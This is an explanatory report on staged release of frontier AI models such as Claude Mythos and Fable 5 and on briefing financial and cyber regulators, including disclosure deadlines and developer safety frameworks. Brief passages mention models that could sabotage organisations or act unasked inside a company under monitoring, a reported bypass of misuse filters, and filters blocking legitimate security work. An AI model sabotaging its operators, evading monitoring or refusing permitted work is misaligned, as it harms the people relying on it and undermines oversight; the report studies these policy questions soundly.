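# Staged Release of Frontier AI Models and Consultation with Financial and Cyber Regulators

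## What staged release and pre-release consultation are

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The same day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large US banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos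 and similar models and to take precautions.

The announcement and the warning illustrate a practice that some developers of frontier models now follow. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Staged release means giving successively wider groups access to such a model, with a decision before each step. Pre-release consultation means informing public authorities, or seeking their views, before the model reaches a wider group. It need not give them a veto. A developer can do either without the other, for example by briefing a central bank the day before releasing a model to everyone, or by releasing a model in stages without telling any officials.

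The authorities involved are financial authorities and cyber agencies. Financial authorities are finance ministries, central banks, and the supervisors of banks, insurers and markets. Cyber agencies are the public bodies responsible for defending computer systems, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the US and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the UK. Financial authorities care about hacking tools because banks depend on each other and on much of the same software and suppliers. They worry about systemic risk, the risk that a disruption spreads through the financial system and harms the wider economy.

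### The stages, and what a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks AI systems from fully closed to fully open, largely by whether users access the model through a website, a programming interface or a download. In 2026, developers mostly stage a release by changing who has access, not how they access the model. A staged release has up to six stages, and a developer can skip some or stop at any of them.

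Every model begins in *internal use*, where only the developer's staff can run it and outsiders may not know it exists. The developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or shelve it, but could not undo a theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

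*Government testers* may get access next. In the US, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes this stage voluntary. Under the text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it opens the model to other trusted partners. This applies to a "covered frontier model", one that the government judges to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. Some testers work outside government. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) interprets the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as calling for outside evaluators to have at least 20 business days of access for most of the large-scale dangers it covers. A developer can end a test at any time, but testers keep what they have learned, so confidentiality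 terms matter more here than the ability to cut off access.

*Vetted partners* come next. The developer picks these organisations individually, as Anthropic did in April. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened the group to more than 200 companies and governments in early June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted to join. The weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud suppliers, so the developer can cut off a partner's access, but the partner will still know about any flaws it has already found. The developer also cannot see everything a partner does. Solaiman points out that users may share a login or a screen.

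*Verified users* get access by meeting published conditions instead of by invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individuals who pass an identity check. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems through authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each. The highest allows up to 25 users and is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks; Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. The company may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* works in a similar way, with a default model, a version with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised model for authorised offensive testing. A developer can easily reverse this stage, as a recent OpenAI rule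 change shows. From 1 September 2026 individual members had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the accounts of those who do not comply return to the standard level of access. The term *restricted access* covers both the vetted-partner stage and the verified-user stage.

At the stage of *general access with misuse classifiers*, anyone with an account can use the model. A misuse classifier is an automated filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Attackers find ways around these filters, and the filters also block some legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also be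 diverted from the model. Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted model in the same family, stayed behind restricted access, so one family can be at two stages at once. The developer can still tighten a filter or ban a user, and corrections to the filter reach everyone at once because all users share the same hosted copy, but the developer cannot recall an attack program that someone has already obtained.

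*Downloadable weights* are the last stage, and the only one that cannot be reversed. Once a developer posts the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can no longer filter their requests, cut anyone off or switch the model off. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down the copies they host, which deters casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a determined person can get the files from anyone who has stored or reposted them. That person can also train the safeguards away, and nobody can make them install a corrected version. A developer can reach this stage by accident. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, Solaiman notes.

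### Flaws, patches and the 90-day custom

Most of the argument over staged release is about what happens between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Suppose a company sells the same payment software to forty banks. When a customer orders a transfer, the software checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the account being debited belongs to that customer. Anyone with a login can enter a stranger's account number and move the money.

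The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system, such as a short program that logs in, runs through a million account numbers and empties each account. The patch is the software change that adds the check, and it protects a bank only once that bank has installed it.

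Coordinated disclosure is the custom by which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows it time to issue a patch before publishing the details. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, gives 90 days as the usual allowance in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, has followed a "90+30" rule since 2021. The maker has 90 days to fix the flaw, and if it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits a further 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch (Willis, 2025).

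Suppose, in the invented case, that the researcher reports the flaw on 1 March, which gives the company until 30 May to patch it. The company releases the patch on 20 April, so the details are due to be published on 20 May. One bank installs the patch within a week, but another tests it until the middle of June, because an update that stopped payments would also be a disaster. From 20 May, every attacker can read how the flaw works while the second bank is still vulnerable. A skilled attacker can start as early as 20 April, by comparing the old and new versions of the software, spotting the added check and working out the flaw from it.

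AI has made that last step much faster. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure*, for Project Zero, that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and that the 30 days allowed for installing it are "no longer meaningful" as protection. Her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that if too many critical patches arrive together, banks may have to choose between staying exposed while they test the patches and risking an outage by testing less.

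Teams that use AI to find flaws, at least, are moving away from the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies the new limits to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, with a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Silvanovich's view is that such a wait mostly creates a false sense of secrecy, and the two teams have not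 resolved this disagreement.

Unlike disclosure rules, which hold back the details of one flaw at a time, a staged release holds back a tool that could find thousands of flaws. It also has no customary timetable. In 2023, Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, but found that serious research on a model's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### The public bodies and what they may do

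These consultations involve seven kinds of public body. Some institutions fill more than one role, such as the Federal Reserve, which is both a central bank and a bank supervisor.

| Body | Example | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | US Treasury | Propose laws, call banks together, coordinate with other departments |
| Central bank | Federal Reserve, Bank of England | Guard financial stability, lend to banks under strain, warn them of threats |
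| Bank supervisor | European Central Bank (ECB), for the largest euro-area banks | Examine banks, demand plans from them, restrict what they do |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | – | Coordinate the work of national financial authorities and promote common policies |
| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | – | Issue warnings and recommendations about risks to the EU's financial system |
| Cyber agency | CISA, NCSC | Share information on threats and advise on defence; CISA can also issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies |
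| AI testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | Test models, usually by agreement with the developer, and report on them |

People use "consultation" for several different dealings between these bodies and a developer, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion. *Informing* means telling an authority what is coming so that it can prepare. Before April, Anthropic privately briefed senior federal officials and consulted CISA on its plan for supervised access, according to Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in Notice & Comment. *Testing* means that the authority or an institute runs the model itself, so it need not take the developer's word. *Advising* means that the authority gives an opinion which the developer may ignore, for instance on which banks should be among the first partners. *Approving* means that the authority has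 the legal power to refuse a release, and a developer that goes ahead anyway breaks the law.

None of the financial authorities in the table has a legal power to approve or delay the release of an AI model. In the US, Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury a part in designing the voluntary access scheme, but under section 3(c) (Federal Register), that section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Congress could still create such a requirement by statute. The EU's financial bodies work through the institutions they oversee. The ECB has asked the largest banks for action plans by 31 October 2026, and the European Systemic Risk Board addressed its warning of 25 June to the financial system and its authorities. The Financial Stability Board cannot give developers orders either. In a published letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to take "appropriate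 steps" to support safe and responsible release (Financial Stability Board, 2026), which is about the most the board's mandate allows.

The European Commission, rather than any financial regulator, comes closest to having the power to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A bank supervisor can limit a bank's own use of a model, but the model stays on sale to everyone else.

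Officials can influence a release without having legal power over it. Three days after the Treasury meeting, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", Bloomberg reported. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned discussions with US officials but instead tied any wide release of models as capable as Mythos to progress on safeguards. Both accounts may be true, and under either one the delay depended on the company's consent.

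### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI set the precedent for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how the company published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months after the first. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Between releases, it studied misuse and bias, and gave four research institutions early access under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

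OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. Anyone could download each version, so no release could be reversed, and the safety of the process depended on learning from a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. The company found minimal evidence of misuse. It also found that it did not control the timetable, because students elsewhere rebuilt the model and one group published its copy, partly to show that this was feasible. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, so that auditors would not fear losing access over an unflattering result.

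The reasons for staging have changed since then. In 2019 OpenAI wanted time for research and for the public to grow warier of what it read, since people could not install anything to protect themselves. In 2026 Anthropic wanted time to find flaws, write patches and get them installed before others had a model as good at breaking into systems. That is why its first partners included software makers and a bank. Anthropic also had stronger evidence of the danger. OpenAI was guarding against a misuse it thought possible, whereas Anthropic's model had already written working exploits, many of them without human steering.

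## The view that developers should decide and brief regulators

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview itself and decided, without being ordered to, not to release it publicly. It chose which organisations would get access and told officials its plans in advance. On one view of staged release, this is the right division of labour, at least until governments build something better. The developer decides when to give access to a model and to whom, and briefs cyber agencies and financial authorities early enough for them to prepare. They can object to the developer's decision but cannot block it.

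### Why the developer is well placed to decide

A developer knows its model before anyone else does, and a cyber agency that wanted to judge a model still in internal use would have to take the company's word or ask for access. The developer also builds the safeguards, which is the point Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses most in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them, and he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the same model could be too dangerous to release in April and acceptable in June because its filters have improved, and the people working on the filters will know that first.

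Another argument for this view is that developers can act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The comparison is self-serving, but the dates support it. The US government issued its executive order on covered frontier models in June, about two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected defenders access. Anthropic also put five versions of its main safety policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July, a pace no legislature matches. The drawback is that a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them.

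A developer can also give defenders a head start without any new law, because it needs only a contract with each partner. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme, as meant to let defenders get ahead before less careful actors had a model with the same abilities. A government doing this itself would have to decide who counts as a defender, who vets them and who is liable if one misuses the model. Anthropic decided such matters privately and could revise its decisions as it went.

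Amodei also argues that when one company adopts a careful practice, others feel pressure to match it, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". As evidence, he reports that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that after a few such conversations those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in the evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he suggests that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. His larger worry is that a company that leads in order to set an example also speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

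### What the written frameworks require

If developers are to decide how to release their models, outsiders will want to know what rules they follow. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. Most of these policies use thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it and adds safeguards once a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also acknowledges that firms find cyber thresholds hard to set and test.

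The three largest US developers differ considerably in what they have put in writing. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below describe versions published in 2025.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | None | – | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | "High": automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards before release | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
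| | "Critical": builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Safeguards during development too | As above |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter protection of the weights, and a written case that release is acceptably safe | An internal governance body |

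Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the last concerns the automation of research, above all AI research. None is specific to hacking. Anthropic says it sets out how it assesses and reduces the risk of cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The best-known delay over cyber risk so far therefore did not follow from any threshold in the company's main safety policy.

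It followed from discretion that Anthropic had just spelled out. Version 3.1 of the policy took effect on 2 April 2026, five days before the Mythos announcement, and made clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic (2026) presented this as a clarification that readers had prompted. The company used to have a duty to pause, not just the freedom to do so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger.

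Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It reasoned that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must match them.

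The first situation is no longer remote. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But the duty applies only if the company also has a clear lead, and Amodei wrote the same month that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, the duty probably does not bind Anthropic, and any decision to hold a model back today is almost certainly voluntary.

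Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and on any release that follows. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board. Both bodies must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic must seek an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers get 30 days and may finish after the decision.

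None of this refers to banks, and none of these documents names financial stability as a ground for delay. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk by examples such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could cover a financial collapse but does not mention one. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer, because it counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as severe harm. But supervisors are often concerned with something other than the size of the loss. A two-day failure of a payment system might cost far less than that and still start a run on a bank. Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" leaves open whether financial instability would count.

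Anthropic's policy also doesn't require it to brief a cyber agency or a financial authority before a release. Its only commitment to share findings with policymakers concerns new chemical and biological weapons. The briefings this view calls for are therefore voluntary. Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos, but it could skip the briefing next time without breaking its own policy.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

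In April, Anthropic's internal tests gave it reason for alarm because Mythos Preview found many flaws and could often write the exploits unaided. The exploits matter more for release because attackers need skill to use a list of flaws, and a model that writes the exploits supplies that skill. Anthropic published a 244-page system card reporting its tests of the model and concluded, in the words of *The Deferral Trap*, that a broad release was "not responsible".

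If competitors were only months behind, shelving the model would have protected people only briefly. Anthropic instead gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing, which grew from just over 50 organisations on 7 April to more than 200 by early June. Anthropic chose the April group itself, whereas the June expansion followed lobbying by organisations that had been left out.

That lobbying exposes a difficulty with letting a company choose. A software maker whose product runs on a billion machines is an easy choice. A mid-sized bank, a clearing house or a supplier of payment software has a weaker claim to be among the first fifty, but a flaw in any of them could still cause problems for others. Anthropic knows its own model well, but it has much less reason to know which firms the financial system depends on. Supervisors do know, so the view still holds if the developer asks them, though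 nothing obliges it to.

US officials heard about the model in advance, but what Anthropic told CISA about individual flaws is not public. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, not Anthropic, called the bank chiefs together on 7 April. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, so at least one bank could already use the model to search its own systems for flaws on the day the others learned of the risk.

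Authorities outside the United States more often had to request briefings than American ones did. In May the Financial Stability Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, requested a briefing on the model for its members, which include finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the largest economies. Banks in those countries run mostly the same operating systems and browsers as American banks, so the flaws were already a problem for them in April. A company that chooses whom to brief will tend to start with its own government, which can help or harm it most.

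### What had changed when Fable 5 opened

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The model still had its dangerous abilities, but the filter between it and its users had changed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as the same model without the safeguards, and notes that Anthropic judged that version too great a cyber risk for public release.

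This fits the condition on safeguards that Anthropic had set in April, and is the clearest example of the rule this view would use to widen access. The developer assesses how much harm a stranger could do with the model when its filters are in place. If that level of harm is acceptable, the developer can release the filtered model to everyone and limit the unfiltered version to organisations it has vetted.

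The rule depends heavily on the filter. The Center for AI Safety points out that if users could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the public would in effect have the model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Anthropic and the US government soon disagreed over this, after reports of a way around the filters. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, Amodei saw no need to withdraw the model. The government shut down both versions with an export-control order later in June. Whichever side was right, Anthropic knew the filters best and still could not persuade the officials it had been briefing.

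### OpenAI's route

OpenAI focused more on checking users, through Trusted Access for Cyber, than on choosing partners. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the scheme's specialised model for authorised offensive testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report how they did it.

A developer that grants access by invitation can know everyone on its list, but the list favours organisations that are already large or well connected. Granting access by verification can reach smaller organisations, such as a two-person firm that looks after a regional bank's network. It also admits people the developer has never met, so more depends on checking identities and noticing when a verified account starts attacking third parties. The difference between the two approaches has shrunk since April, because Anthropic now runs its own tiered verification programme as well as giving access to chosen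 partners.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, then its newest model, but made clear that it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing work on a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos in April, but that model was already finished, whereas OpenAI interrupted development. Astra has since gone on general release.

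Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that a company should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether voluntarily or under compulsion, rather than be asked for a fixed delay. Axios adds that nothing guarantees either company will take that time, and that market pressure will influence the decision. The article also lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. A framework that leaves decisions to the company's leadership, on the advice of an internal group, depends a good deal on who is in that group.

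### The delays announced on 30 November 2026

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, disclosed several decisions that press reports often conflated. The decisions concern different stages of a model's life cycle and have different outcomes.

The best-known example is Anthropic's six-week delay, from November to January, in pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI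 model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

In a separate decision that bears more directly on staged release, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which has delayed some launches. The essay, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), describes the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's article treats the six weeks as the length of this pause, but Constantin treats the six-week delay and the release pause as separate. A bank's security team can plan around January for the training decision, but the release pause has no end date and will last until Anthropic decides that its classifiers are good enough.

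The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. A model that can break into systems can also do damage from inside the company, either because an employee misuses it or because it acts in ways nobody asked for. Anthropic is trying a further restriction on models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after training, it will not use them in research meant to make later models more capable.

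The essay is the best evidence that a developer will delay without an order. In it, Anthropic gives its reason for pausing releases, accepts later launches and admits that its own classifiers fell short. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Outsiders cannot check the classifiers' result from the essay, because Anthropic has described neither the pass mark nor how far below it they fell.

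Nolan also reported rumours, then unconfirmed, that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. The developers' case is strongest here because nobody else could have known about the weaknesses, early publication would have helped attackers, and the companies went to officials before the public. The US government then briefed Britain's cyber agency, so a close ally learned second-hand of a flaw in shared infrastructure.

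### Can a company judge its own model?

The obvious objection is that developers have a financial interest in the decision. A company earns more if it releases a model sooner, but it may also gain by warning that the model is too dangerous to release, because the warning is good advertising for the model's power. Anthropic warned about Mythos in April, released Fable 5 in June and raised $81 billion in November in what Ortutay calls the largest initial public offering on record. The Next Web, in a timeline of the company's year, treats the combination of warnings and growth as a paradox.

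In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began the series, Amodei notes that critics accuse his company of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit itself. He also concedes that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees about the incentives but asks why the leading company should set the pace. He points out that it was preparing to sell shares and talking up a $30 trillion market at the time. The argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because the leader of the front-running company would still find it easiest to believe in the kind of caution that keeps the company ahead.

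Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the November announcement, Nolan reports. This is only limited evidence that the warnings are marketing, because one morning's share price cannot show why investors bought. They may simply have thought that a six-week delay was worthwhile if it avoided a scandal. The rise does weaken Amodei's claim that the delay is "very substantial" in so close a race, because shareholders did not behave as if the company had lost something substantial.

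The advertising theory does not explain other facts well. Moving senior engineers off the teams that build models is expensive and makes poor advertising. Filters that turn away paying security professionals lose sales every day. Software makers can check the claim to have found thousands of flaws, because they receive the reports and can see whether the bugs are real. A company that merely wanted attention would have chosen a claim that was harder to test. Still, Anthropic is not a neutral judge. Mowshowitz, who has followed its decisions closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. That seems a fair reading of a record that includes both the Mythos decision and the abandoned promise to pause.

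Control of information may be a bigger problem than motive. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about each major model, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A regulator who gets a briefing likewise hears what the company thinks is relevant, and the company may not know what is relevant to a payment system.

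Anthropic has responded by letting outsiders work inside the company. CyberScoop reports that staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". They can see things that a system card leaves out, which partly addresses the point about information, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic's policy also sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for the outside organisations that review its risk reports, which may have no financial stake in the company. The chief executive, who shares the final decision, is a billionaire with a financial interest in the company, which has just gone public.

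Anthropic does not defend self-judgement as a permanent arrangement either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* suggests that its recommendations would probably be best applied across the industry by having third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require testing and outside evaluation, and to hold developers accountable. By November Amodei wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, and a law that could block the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. His list of what keeps a model under control includes whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and by adding "or required" he gives up much of the view that developers should decide.

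The remaining argument is that developers should decide for now, because no public body yet has the staff and legal power to judge these models and only the developer can act in time for the next one. That is persuasive for a sudden discovery like the one in April, but less so for a release planned months ahead. In that case, a company has time to write down how often its filters may fail, let an outsider measure them and tell supervisors the result before it opens the model. This needs no new law and would answer much of the suspicion about developers' motives. In its policy, Anthropic moves in the other direction, maintaining that AI is changing too fast for it to give highly specific detail in advance on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

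## The view that government should review models before release

An outside test of a company's filters is hard to rely on if the company decides whether the test takes place. Supporters of government review instead want a public body to examine every frontier model before it reaches a wider group. Some want the government only to test and advise, while others want it to have the legal power to block a release after a bad result. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order that provided only for testing and advice, and ten days later the administration forced two models off the market.

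### Why a government might judge better than a developer

One argument for government review is that the government may know about threats that developers don't. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. It may know that a hostile state has already broken into a maker of payment software and needs only a working exploit to reach that company's customers. A developer can measure how well its model writes exploits, but it cannot know which exploits an enemy lacks. The agency often cannot share what it knows, because that might reveal how it found out. Its knowledge can therefore affect a release only if the people who have it examine the model themselves.

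Developers also do not own most of the systems an attacker would break. If someone uses a model to stop a bank's payments, the bank and its customers lose first, and the central bank may then have to lend to keep the damage from spreading. The developer might suffer some harm to its reputation and perhaps lose a lawsuit. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities, and a company that judges a release by its own accounts will tend to underweight them, however honest it is. A government answers to voters for the power supply and the banks, so it has more reason to take these costs into account.

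A government does not sell the models it reviews, and a public tester sees models from several competitors, so it can tell whether an ability is new or already exists in other products. In the US this tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings before release, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to PixelMind AI.

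But governments have interests of their own, even when they have nothing to sell. The U.S. government is not a neutral reviewer of Anthropic's models, because it is both a customer of the company and its opponent in court. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. An agency that breaks into systems with a model has some reason to keep that model from foreign defenders, who might patch the flaws the agency relies on. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks failed over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The two sides were still in court over this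 in July.

### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up

On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement for developers to give the government their safety tests (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought back review before release, but the review is voluntary and covers only hacking ability.

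Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a set threshold on the benchmark counts as a covered frontier model.

A developer may ask the government whether a model still in training passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the White House's National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets and limit who may see what. The developer and the government may also jointly choose which trusted partners get the model early, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises compulsory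 licensing.

In the text published in the Federal Register, the 30 days of government access come before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe them as coming before public release, which happens later. Had the order existed in the spring, the government could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic opened it to the partners in Project Glasswing. Public release might have followed months later or not at all.

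The Treasury helps design the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about a designation. The order does not name the Federal Reserve or any bank supervisor, and they could take part only as "other agencies, as appropriate". The benchmark measures cyber capability, so a model would qualify for its general ability to break into systems. A bank's or clearing house's particular exposure to the model would matter, if at all, only when the two sides choose partners.

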